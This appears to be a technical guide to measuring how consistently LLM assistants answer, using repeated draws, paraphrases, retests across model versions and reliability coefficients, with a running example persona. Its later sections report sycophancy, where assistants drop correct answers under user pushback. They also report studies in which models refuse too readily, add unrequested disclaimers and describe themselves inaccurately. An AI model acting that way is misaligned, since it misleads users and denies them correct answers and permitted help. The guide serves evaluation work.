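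Agreement with the most common answer and entropy also change with $k$, the number of draws. If an assistant is equally likely to say yes or no to an item, the most common answer makes up 69% of the draws on average when $k = 5$, but 59% when $k = 20$, because small samples are more often lopsided by chance. Entropy averages 0.83 bits with 5 draws, although the true value is 1 bit. Pairwise agreement averages 0.50 for any $k$, which makes it the best main figure for comparing studies, although its precision still depends on $k$.

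Five answers per prompt can be enough for a rough check. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) sampled four OpenAI and Anthropic models five times on each of 130 prompts, at temperature 0.7. The entropy of five answers can take only a few values, but most of the useful information lay in whether all five agreed. Disagreement also predicted wrong answers moderately well. A random prompt that the model answered wrongly had higher entropy than a random one it answered correctly with probability 0.64 to 0.80, depending on the model, where chance would be 0.5.

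The any-change share and pairwise agreement can look different on the same data. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) ran open models five times at temperature 0.7 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. Llama-3.1 405B had a pairwise agreement of 83.3%, but gave the same answer in all five runs on only 73.4% of questions. If every question had been equally unstable, with one usual answer and one alternative, that pairwise agreement would have meant identical answers on about 62% of questions. The actual figure was higher, so the changes must have been concentrated in some of the questions. A tester comparing personas should check which questions changed, since a persona could make answers more consistent in one subject and less consistent in another without changing the average.

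Accuracy scores don't show most of this variation. The accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B varied by only 2.32 percentage points between runs, but just 37.9% of its answers were the same in all five. A model's accuracy stays the same if it replaces one wrong answer with another, or if new correct answers offset its new errors. Qwen2 7B, the smallest model that Nalbandyan and colleagues tested, had low accuracy but the highest agreement on MMLU-Pro, at 92.5%.

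Pinhanez and colleagues asked each question ten times and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. They gave models two multiple-choice exams, one general and one medical, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. On the general exam, Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79% of questions at the lowest temperature and 50% at the highest, while its average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. Llama 3.3 70B's consistency fell from 98% to 94%. The three larger models were much more consistent than the small ones, but Pinhanez and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may have memorised more of the exam in training.

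They treat nine matches out of ten as equivalent to giving one answer 99% of the time, which seems too generous. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would meet this threshold on 74% of such questions, and one that gives it 80% of the time would meet it on 38%. They therefore count as "consistent" many answers that a user would see change.

Their medical exam is relevant to personas that a developer trains into a model. They used it to compare four models fine-tuned on medical texts with the same models before fine-tuning. At temperature 0.3, fine-tuning raised the share of consistent answers from 72% to 96% in one pair and lowered it from 79% to 75% in another. Consistency changed even though none of this training concerned personality, which is another reason to include a fine-tuned control.

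### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Repeated draws are still necessary at temperature 0 because rounding errors can change an answer, as they did in the Thinking Machines test. In ordinary arithmetic, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ and $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ are both 0.1. On a computer, the first comes to 0 because 0.1 is too small to alter any digit the machine keeps for so large a number.

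Thinking Machines found that a language model's answers to the same request can vary because the server processes requests together in batches of varying size. The same batch gives the same result every time. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but this plays no part when a model is answering. Routines that prevent the variation took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 short requests, compared with 26 seconds for standard software.

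A larger batch does not always change a model's answer more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a small Qwen model answered one prompt at temperature 0, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the answer diverged from the original at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 it did not change. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reviews research that found that the type and number of processors and the numerical precision can also alter answers.

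Another cause of variation could affect persona-rich configurations more than plain ones. To save time, servers often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another request starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) explains that this reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can change the answer even when requests arrive one at a time. A long description of Mara gives a server more to reuse than an empty system prompt does. Nobody appears to have measured whether this makes a noticeable difference between personas, but a control prompt of the same length would account for it.

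Even if assistants were perfectly deterministic at temperature 0, testing them only at that setting would miss differences in how consistently they answer when randomness is on. An assistant with a 51% chance of saying yes and one with a 99% chance both say yes every time at temperature 0. With randomness on, users would get much less consistent answers from the first assistant.

Testers can also believe they have set the temperature to 0 when they have not. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states that a temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7 is ignored. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports the same of DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose documentation says that setting a temperature causes no error but has no effect. Two runs of one prompt at a nominal temperature of 0 reached the same answer by different reasoning, and one used about 13% more reasoning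 tokens.

### Deciding when two free-text answers match

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but most conversations with an assistant produce free text. Two sampled responses almost never match word for word, so the judge has to sort them by meaning. When a task has a definite result, a simple rule can extract it. For arithmetic problems, Arana and colleagues took the final number from each answer and treated 26 and 26.00 as the same.

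For open-ended answers, a common method uses a language model to judge whether two responses imply each other, and puts them in the same group if they do. Semantic entropy is the entropy computed over these groups rather than over the exact texts. Grouping can be difficult because one response may seem close enough to two others that disagree. For example, "replace it soon" may seem close enough to both "replace the machine now" and "keep it until it fails".

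It is usually better to fix a short list of labels before seeing any responses. For the washing machine, these might be "repair", "replace" and "depends on the cost". The choice of labels greatly affects the result. In one task, Arana and colleagues asked for three colours in a particular computer format and recorded only whether the format was right. Under that rule, "red, green, blue" agrees with "pink, grey, brown". The rule is sensible for testing whether an assistant follows instructions, but it can't show whether the assistant has favourite colours.

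Labelling answers by what they recommend is especially important for personas. Mara might say "mend it" in one draw and tell a story about a bilge pump in the next, recommending repair both times. A method that compared wording would score her as less consistent than the plain assistant, which repeats stock phrases. The judge should apply the same labels to both configurations, and testers need to estimate how often it mislabels answers.

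### Writing rewordings that mean the same

To test invariance, the tester prepares several wordings of each item and keeps the system prompt the same. People can write the wordings, or a language model can produce them in bulk. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) describes one method in which a language model replaces words with synonyms that fit the context, and another in which a separate procedure changes the sentence structure. Using both is a good idea, because a model might answer consistently under one kind of change but not the other.

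Checking that paraphrases keep the original meaning is harder than writing them. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, had a model write 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each. One of the two researchers checked every paraphrase, and about 7% needed small corrections. Even so, two paraphrases in their published example differ in meaning. The original question asks whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether governments should abolish tuition fees, and the other asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial burden. A thoughtful person could easily say no to the first paraphrase and yes to the second, but an assistant that did so would lose points.

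A stricter check uses more than one reader. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests how models cope with typing errors, added symbols, extra context and paraphrases. A change counted as harmless if it left the correct answer the same and removed nothing needed to find it. A language model checked 100 examples of each kind of change on each exam, and three experts also checked 35 examples of each of the riskiest kinds. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. This standard works for exam questions because they have a correct answer. For opinion questions, the tester could ask several people whether anyone could reasonably answer the two versions differently, and drop the pair if they say yes.

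The rest of the prompt also needs to stay constant. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires equivalent wordings to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The ten prompts in *SCORE* would fail this test because only some include an instruction to reason step by step. Nalbandyan and colleagues' results across prompts therefore mix sensitivity to wording with the benefit of reasoning. One of the ten prompts also sharply lowered every model's accuracy on two exams, for no obvious reason, and they excluded it from their analysis of those exams.

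Answer options are part of the wording too. *Evaluating Response Reliability Under Varying Likert-Scale Formulations in Survey-Style MCQA* pairs 1,235 survey questions with five rewordings of the answer scale and six orders of the options. An assistant might choose "somewhat agree" from one scale and "neutral" from another even when the question is the same. The tester should vary the options separately from the question, or keep them fixed.

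Paraphrases written by a language model may be too easy a test. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.38 percentage points across six exams, while the worst change to individual letters, words or spacing lowered it by 6.49. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 points from paraphrasing and 9.32 from the smaller changes. One reason they suggest for the mild effect of paraphrasing on most models is that a language model tidies up a question as it rewrites it. Real users make typing mistakes and leave things out, so a realistic set of rewordings should include some of their messages.

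### What agreement across paraphrases can conceal

Alhetelah and Ahmad asked five models their questions at temperature 0 and required an answer of "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an average of about 90% or 91% of the answers to each question matched the model's most common answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored somewhat lower. The DeepSeek figure probably also includes some sampling noise, because the temperature setting has no effect on that model.

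The models differed much more on Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between answers to the original questions and their paraphrases, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the model gave its answers at random but in the same proportions. Claude scored 0.665, Gemini 0.642, DeepSeek 0.638, Llama 0.312 and GPT-3.5 0.307.

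Skewed answers can lower kappa even when raw agreement stays the same. Suppose two assistants each give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase 90% of the time. If one says yes to half of all questions, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If the other says yes to 90% of them, chance agreement is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ and kappa is 0.44. The second assistant is no more likely to change its answer when a user rewords a question. But its high agreement is weaker evidence that it responds to the question's meaning, because an assistant that almost always said yes would score well regardless of the question.

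Raw agreement and kappa are both worth reporting in a comparison of personas, because a persona that says yes to nearly everything could have excellent raw agreement and a poor kappa. Readers also need to check how a study defines its terms. For example, Alhetelah and Ahmad use "pairwise agreement" for how often two different models give the same answer, rather than how often two runs of one model do.

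### Questions that ask for agreement

Evaluators should test agreement-seeking questions separately from ordinary paraphrases. A user who asks "This plan is sensible, right?" instead of "Is this plan sensible?" is asking about the same fact, but also shows which answer they hope to hear. Averaging results from both kinds of rewording would mix up sensitivity to wording with a tendency to please.

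Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, separated variation across repeated runs from variation caused by rewording. They changed yes-or-no questions by substituting synonyms, substituting antonyms, adding an expression that seeks agreement, or adding a stronger expression of that kind. Many open and commercial models became more likely to say yes when the question sought agreement. Some of these tendencies were present before post-training, which did not fully remove them.

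Rewordings that used antonyms caused particular trouble. They need careful scoring because the right answer normally reverses. An assistant that says yes to "Is the valve open?" should say no to "Is the valve closed?". A tester who forgot to reverse the labels would count that assistant as inconsistent and count one that said yes both times as consistent.

Other studies have found effects in the opposite direction. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measures how ending a question with "right?" changes the answers of 106 models. On average the ending lowered the share of affirmative answers by about 7 percentage points, but it raised the share for some models. Part of the difference came from the words "yes" and "no". One model's increase shrank from 32 points to 4 when it had to answer with the letters A and B, whose meanings the test alternated. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*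 (2025) compares neutral choices with forms such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree". The models in that study leaned towards "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement.

These results suggest that leading questions can shift answers a long way in either direction, depending on the model and the form of the answer. They do not support a general rule that assistants say yes to such questions. Testers should report the direction of the shift for each configuration, because large opposite shifts could cancel out in an average over several models.

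### Rewording with the randomness off

One way to isolate the effect of wording is to remove the sampling. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, write $k$ paraphrases of a prompt, answer each by always taking the top token, which researchers call greedy decoding, and compute the share that match the commonest answer:

$$\text{PC@}k = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}$$

This metric is $M$ computed over paraphrases instead of repeated draws. Its average over prompts was 23.8% for a very small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Removing 32% of the parameters and retraining the model to imitate a larger one raised the average to 55.9%. Flouro and Chadwick conclude that compression can make models more reliable by removing redundant pathways.

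The evidence for that is mixed. In a separate test with ten paraphrases of each of 50 prompts, compression raised consistency only from 0.296 to 0.316 on arithmetic and lowered it from 0.440 to 0.232 on factual questions. Some of the original model's apparent inconsistency also came from differences in answer format, which grouping answers by meaning would have removed. Agreement also needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy. In the paper's best example, the original model gave various answers, including Jupiter, when asked for the largest planet, while the compressed model answered "the sun" in six of ten cases.

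With any model, greedy decoding can also turn a tiny effect of wording into a complete change of answer. Suppose an assistant's chance of saying yes is 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.48 on four wordings of a question. Under greedy decoding it answers yes, no, yes and no, so its answer appears to depend entirely on the wording. Under normal sampling, users would get a nearly even mix of yes and no on all four. Greedy decoding can hide a large effect too. If rewording a question lowers the chance of a yes from 0.95 to 0.55, the greedy answer stays the same, although the assistant has gone from almost always saying yes to saying it only slightly more than half the time.

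### Separating wording from chance

Taking several draws on each of several wordings avoids these problems. For an item with two possible answers and $W$ wordings, let $p_w$ be the chance of a yes on wording $w$ and $\bar p$ the average of those chances. The total variance of the answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, splits exactly into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w (p_w-\bar p)^2}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w p_w(1-p_w)}_{\text{sampling}}$$

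Two assistants can both say yes half the time, one because its answer depends on how the question is worded, and the other because its answer varies between runs whatever the wording.

| | Wording-sensitive assistant | Undecided assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes on each wording | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Variance from wording | 0.16 | 0 |
| Variance from sampling | 0.09 | 0.25 |
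| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise agreement, same wording | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise agreement, different wordings | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Pooling all the draws would make the two assistants look identical. Testing with only one wording would make the wording-sensitive assistant look much steadier, yet two users who asked it the same question in different words would get different answers more often than matching ones. Its developer could partly fix this by having the software put each question into a standard form, but that would not help the undecided assistant.

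The last two rows also suggest a way to analyse real data. The tester compares how often two answers agree when they come from the same wording with how often they agree when they come from different wordings. A gap between the two rates shows that wording matters. This method works with any number of possible answers. It also avoids an error that arises when the tester estimates the wording variance directly. With only five draws on each of four wordings, the undecided assistant's observed rates would differ by chance, so the estimated variance would average about 0.04 even though the true value is 0.

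One run per wording is not enough to separate the two parts. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in correct answers in much the same way, and found that changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of it in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each version once, so they describe these shares as upper bounds that include any sampling noise. The prompt changes also included typing errors and stray symbols, so the shares do not measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

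Messing reports that wording mattered far less on MMLU, one of the same exams, where terms involving the prompt made up only 2.7% of the variance. The two results are more compatible than they look, because Messing used four ordinary prompt variants and calculated the uncertainty in a model's average score. In that average, a question lost under one wording can cancel a question gained. Romanou and colleagues looked at changes in individual questions, which are what matter to a user who asks only one.

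How much of the variation comes from wording and how much from chance also depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variation in creative answers among prompt, model and repeated sampling. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in originality and sampling for 11%. For fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and sampling for 34%. A persona could plausibly make an assistant's opinions more consistent without doing the same for the length of its replies, so testers need a separate breakdown of the variation for each kind of answer.

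A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more wordings and more draws. Suppose the wording-sensitive assistant's four rates are typical of all the ways users might put the question, and the tester can afford 20 draws per item. The error in the estimated yes rate depends on how the tester spends them:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{W}+\frac{0.09}{20}}$$

Twenty draws on one wording give a standard error of 0.41, which makes the estimate almost useless. Five wordings with four draws each reduce the error to 0.19, and ten wordings with two draws each reduce it to 0.14. Twenty wordings with one draw each would reduce it to 0.11, but the tester couldn't measure repeatability without repeated draws on the same wording. Ten wordings with two draws each is a reasonable choice if the tester can find ten that are equivalent, and five with four draws each if not. Mara and the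 plain assistant should answer the same wordings, because whichever got easier ones would look steadier than it is.

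## Repeating the test on later days and model versions

Repeated draws and rewordings show how an assistant behaves on the day of the test. A company that puts Mara on its help desk also needs to know whether she will behave the same way in three months, after the provider has changed its servers and perhaps the model itself.

### From mood and memory to server updates

Psychologists call this kind of stability test-retest reliability. They measure it by giving the same people the same questionnaire on two occasions and correlating the two sets of scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2, a well-tested personality questionnaire. Reliability also limits how well a score can predict anything, because random error weakens correlations. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 cannot be expected to correlate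 with behaviour above $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$, even if the tester measures the behaviour perfectly.

People's scores change between occasions partly because of mood and tiredness. Memory makes scores more similar, since people who remember their first answers may repeat them. Psychologists leave weeks between the two tests partly to let people forget.

A language model cannot draw on its earlier answers in a new conversation with any memory feature switched off. Mood and fatigue can change a person's answers between tests. For a language model, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) instead lists random sampling, rounding differences and silent updates, which are unannounced changes by the provider to a model or its servers. Lin considers silent updates the greatest threat to reproducibility when the temperature is set to 0.

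Sampling and rounding cause as much variation between two responses drawn a minute apart as between two drawn a month apart. A model update adds variation only between responses drawn before it and those drawn after it, so a tester who finishes in one afternoon will probably miss it. If a tester runs the plain assistant in May and the Mara persona in June, the effect of an update between the two tests may look like an effect of the persona.

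Updates do not always change a model's answers. Lin describes research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable in fortnightly tests over about four months, even though the tests spanned two versions. Other research found that stability over time varied by model, questionnaire and trait. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, so the tester has to repeat the test when the version changes.

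### Scheduling the retest

Many providers offer a model under a dated name, which refers to one fixed release (a snapshot), and under a general name that moves to the newest release. Testing both helps locate the cause of a change. If Mara's answers change only under the general name, the new release is the likely cause. If they change under the dated name too, the provider has probably altered how it serves the model. Lin recommends testing through the programming interface rather than the chat website, because websites usually don't let users choose a version and may add stored memories or custom instructions.

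The interval between tests should depend on how long the developer needs the assistant to stay predictable, since the assistant has no memory of earlier tests that would need to fade. Testing every week for three months would suit a help desk, with an extra test whenever the provider announces a new version. Spreading the draws over the same hours on each testing day also helps, because the number of other users affects rounding in the model's calculations, and results from a quiet Sunday and a busy Monday might otherwise differ for reasons unrelated to any update.

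On each testing day, the tester should ask at least some of the items several times, each time in a new conversation. Without these same-day repeats, sampling noise can look like change over time. For example, if an assistant has a 75% chance of answering yes to a yes-or-no item, one answer from January and one from February will differ 37.5% of the time even if the assistant has not changed.

Same-day repeats solve this problem in the same way that repeated draws on one wording do for rewordings. Suppose the chance of a yes really falls from 90% in January to 60% in February. Two January draws agree with probability 0.82 and two February draws with probability 0.52, an average of 0.67. A January draw and a February draw agree with probability

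$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

The gap of 0.09 is the square of the change in the yes rate, and it would be zero if the rate had stayed the same. With five draws on each day, the observed fall of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 26 points, so one item is not enough to detect the gap and the tester has to average it over many items.

Both configurations should run on every testing day. If the gap between same-day and different-day agreement is 0.01 for the plain assistant and 0.06 for Mara, the update has affected Mara more, perhaps because the new version follows the persona description differently. Testing Mara alone would show the change but not whether the persona contributed to it.

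Researchers can set a rule for the number of runs in advance. Lin suggests running a questionnaire between 5 and 100 times, or until the 95% confidence interval around the average score narrows to, say, ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, that takes about $(1.96 \times 0.5 / 0.2)^2 \approx 24$ runs. Lin also warns that a researcher's own software may reuse stored replies, and suggests turning off this reuse or adding a unique code to each prompt. Turning it off is better for testing repeatability, because a unique code makes every input slightly different.

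A repeat test should keep everything except the date the same, including the wording. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models a set of questionnaires with one set of instructions in April 2026 and another in late June. Some models' answers shifted, but the researchers acknowledge that updates during those two months may have contributed. Running both sets of instructions in June would have separated the effect of wording from that of time.

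The number of items in each request also matters. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave models a 68-item questionnaire in a single request, then split it into 12 requests. The split changed the answers of all five models they tried it on, with the largest change in Llama 4 Maverick. When a model answers many items at once, its earlier answers can influence the later ones. A tester who changed the grouping between January and February could easily mistake the effect of the new grouping for the effect of a model update.

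A retest can also become impossible. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė later tried to collect more answers from their 37 models but could not get them from four, because the hosting service had withdrawn those models or kept limiting access. The tester should save the exact prompts, settings, dates and raw responses from the first day, since they may be impossible to recreate.

### What the intraclass correlation measures

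Many studies summarise a retest with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in scores that lies between the things measured, as opposed to between repeated measurements of the same thing:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

A psychologist's study measures people, whereas a test of one assistant usually measures its responses to items, such as how strongly it agrees with each of 50 statements. An ICC of 1 means each item gets the same score on every run, and an ICC near 0 means scores for the same item differ about as much as scores for different items.

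There are several versions, which treat a shift between runs differently. Suppose an assistant rates three statements 2, 3 and 4 in January and 3, 4 and 5 in February. Every score has risen by one point, but the order and spacing of the statements are unchanged. ICC(1) counts the rise as error. With $k$ runs, its estimate is

$$\text{ICC}(1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

where $MS_B$ is $k$ times the variance of the item averages and $MS_W$ is the average variance between runs of the same item. Here the item averages are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so $MS_B = 2$ and $MS_W = 0.5$, which gives $1.5/2.5 = 0.60$.

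ICC(3,1) first removes any shift that affects all the items equally, so it measures consistency and ignores absolute agreement:

$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_E}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

$MS_E$ is the variation that remains after allowing for each item's average and each run's average. In the example nothing remains, so ICC(3,1) is 1. That value is reasonable when only the ranking of the items matters. But an unannounced update that made Mara one point more agreeable on every item would leave ICC(3,1) unchanged, so ICC(1) is better for detecting change over time.

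### A persona can raise the coefficient without reducing noise

Both versions depend on how widely the item scores are spread, so two assistants whose answers vary by the same amount between runs can get different results. This could happen if the plain assistant's answers to most statements were near the middle of the scale, while Mara agreed strongly with some and disagreed strongly with others.

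| | Plain assistant | Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between items | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Error variance between runs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ICC | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.32 points | 0.32 points |

A developer who looked only at the ICC would conclude that the persona had made the assistant far more stable. If the persona doubled the error variance to 0.2, Mara's answers would be noisier, but her ICC would still be $0.9/1.1 \approx 0.82$, well above the plain assistant's 0.50. This could easily happen in practice, since character training strengthened the preferences of the models Maiya and colleagues tested.

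The ICC was designed to show whether a test can distinguish between the things it measures, and it is useful for that. An error of 0.32 points is a serious problem if all the items score between 2.8 and 3.2, but a minor one if they range from 1 to 5. To compare two configurations, the tester also needs the error itself. The tester can report the standard deviation between runs of the same item, in points on the scale, and the share of repeated answers that match exactly, which is pairwise agreement applied across days.

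Exact agreement also has a weakness, because an assistant that chose the middle of the scale every time would score 100%. Reporting the spread of item scores alongside the error and agreement shows when this has happened.

### How stable questionnaire answers are

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested how well models can stand in for human survey respondents. They gave each model details of real Lithuanian employees, such as age, education and job, and had it answer a questionnaire about work as each person would. To measure reliability, they repeated this 20 times for each of 30 employees on 31 models. For the 30 models with enough complete answers, ICC(1) ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87.

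They compare these figures with a published human average of 0.78 and conclude that most models are at least as reliable as a person who retakes the survey. The comparison favours the models, because all their repeats were run within hours, while people are usually retested weeks apart. The test measured sampling noise and could hardly have detected a model update.

GPT-5.4-mini had one of the lowest ICCs, 0.67, but on the statement "I don't like changes" it chose 2 out of 5 in 552 of 560 draws. The simulated employees were the subjects being measured, and because the model gave nearly all of them the same answer, there was almost no variance between them on this item. If it treated other items the same way, its low ICC may be due as much to this lack of variance as to noise. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead compared the ranking of all 68 items from one repeat to the next, the model's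 average correlation was 0.88.

Shao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini was among the most consistent of the nine models. They measured ICC(3,1) across items, which ranged from statements about fairness, which most models agreed with, to statements about enjoying cruelty, which most rejected. The tasks also differed, since these models answered as themselves rather than as simulated people. Even so, the model's rank depended heavily on what the coefficient compared, so a league table should never mix ICCs across simulated people with ICCs across items.

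A high coefficient can also come from a single line of a persona's description. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's test, the models' answers to "I don't like changes" closely followed how personally relevant the employee had said the changes at work were. The average correlation was −0.72, compared with −0.14 among the real employees. The answers were repeatable mainly because the models kept applying this crude rule, and they had almost no relation to what the same employees had actually said (average correlation 0.05).

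Shao and colleagues ran their seven questionnaires, 157 items in all, five times each in Chinese and English. Reliability was high for most models and lowest for Kimi-K2, though still substantial. A classifier trained on four of the runs identified which model had produced the answers in the fifth with about 84% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Each model's answers therefore had a recognisable and repeatable pattern, at least within the eight days of testing.

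Missing answers inflate these reliability figures. If a model declined an item or gave an unusable reply, the software asked again, up to five attempts, and kept the first valid answer. Even then, 13.3% of answers were missing, and the share reached 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The ICC used only items with a valid answer in all five runs. If a model answered an item in three runs and declined it in two, the item was excluded even though the model had been inconsistent. In a comparison of personas, this rule would overstate the reliability of one that refused erratically. Recording the first reply and counting a refusal as an answer would avoid the problem.

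Averaging can hide inconsistency too. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request. Three items happened to appear twice with identical prompts, which gave 139 usable pairs of answers. Only 70.5% of the pairs matched exactly, and the correlation between first and second answers was 0.55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. When they averaged each model's standardised answers over those items, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915.

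Averaging should produce a difference of this kind, although the two results come from different items and three items are too few for a precise estimate. If a single answer has a random error of 0.6 points, the average of 35 answers has an error of about $0.6/\sqrt{35} \approx 0.1$. The average is a good guide to a model's general tendency, but the exact-match rate is much closer to what a user experiences.

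### Stable self-descriptions and actual behaviour

All these studies measure models' answers to questions about themselves or about people they are imitating. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether these answers match behaviour. Earlier studies using human personality questionnaires had found a mismatch, but this might have been because human traits describe language models badly. Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about assistant behaviours, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers.

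Twenty-five models each answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. The answers formed five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models' self-descriptions were stable, with correlations between runs of at least 0.965.

Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary requests that invited the relevant behaviour without requiring it, and collected five replies to each request. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 replies, and three language models rated all of them. The human and model ratings agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

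Noise in the human ratings cannot explain most of this mismatch. The ratings were reliable enough that a perfect self-description could have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet their correlation with self-described guardedness was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, although with only 25 models the confidence interval included zero. Models that described themselves as wordy also did not write noticeably longer replies.

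The form of the question also mattered. In some items, the model chose among four courses of action in a described situation, while in others it said how far a statement applied to it. The models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, even when both kinds covered the same behaviour. A model's stable description of itself may therefore not match even its stable choices in a hypothetical case.

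Using a language model to check the self-descriptions could make them look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language models but at only 0.18 with ratings from people. This single comparison only just reached statistical significance, but it is a good reason to include human raters.

Contreras compared models without giving them personas, so the study does not show whether a persona changes a model's self-description and behaviour together. It does show that stable questionnaire scores are not evidence of stable behaviour. Mara might agree with the statement "I never flatter anyone" in all 30 runs in January and again in March, and still praise a customer's terrible business plan.

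A developer can test whether Mara's bluntness will last by giving her the same plans to criticise on each testing day and comparing the replies. If a language model judges the replies, an unannounced update to the judge could look like a change in Mara. The developer can check for this by having the judge rate the January replies again in March, mixed with the new ones and with the dates removed.

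## Measuring how often the assistant gives way to pushback

The tests described so far end once the assistant has answered. Real users often dispute the answer, and an assistant that then drops a correct one is hard to rely on, even if its first answers are consistent. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means siding with what the user believes or wants to hear over the truth. In the basic test, the tester asks a question, records the answer, objects to it and records the second answer. Repeating this over many items gives the flip rate after pushback.

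This rate is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Some answers would have changed without any objection, some changes are corrections, and small differences in how the tester words the objection can greatly affect the result.

### One question and one objection

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the test, the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models did seven classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies, and then faced one of five challenges to their answers. On average they changed 46% of those answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Those models are long out of date, but later tests follow much the same steps.

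Replies to a challenge often contain no clear answer. Laban and colleagues could extract an answer from more than 95% of first replies but only 82% of replies to the challenge, mostly because the replies rambled. They then asked for a final answer, which gave them both a first and a final answer in 97% of conversations. Without this question, a tester would lose many of the conversations in which the assistant wavered.

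The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the answer changed. Command-XL apologised in 43% of conversations but changed its answer in only 15%, while Claude 2 apologised in 14% and changed its answer in 57%. Mara is blunt and doesn't apologise, so a judge who relied on tone would probably overestimate how firm she is.

Laban and colleagues also calculated separate flip rates for right and wrong first answers. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two answers, these are

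$$F_{\text{right}} = P(a_2 \neq a_1 \mid a_1 \text{ right}), \qquad F_{\text{wrong}} = P(a_2 \neq a_1 \mid a_1 \text{ wrong})$$

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell because about 88 of every 100 answers were right to begin with, so it abandoned about 9 right answers and could correct at most 3 or 4 wrong ones.

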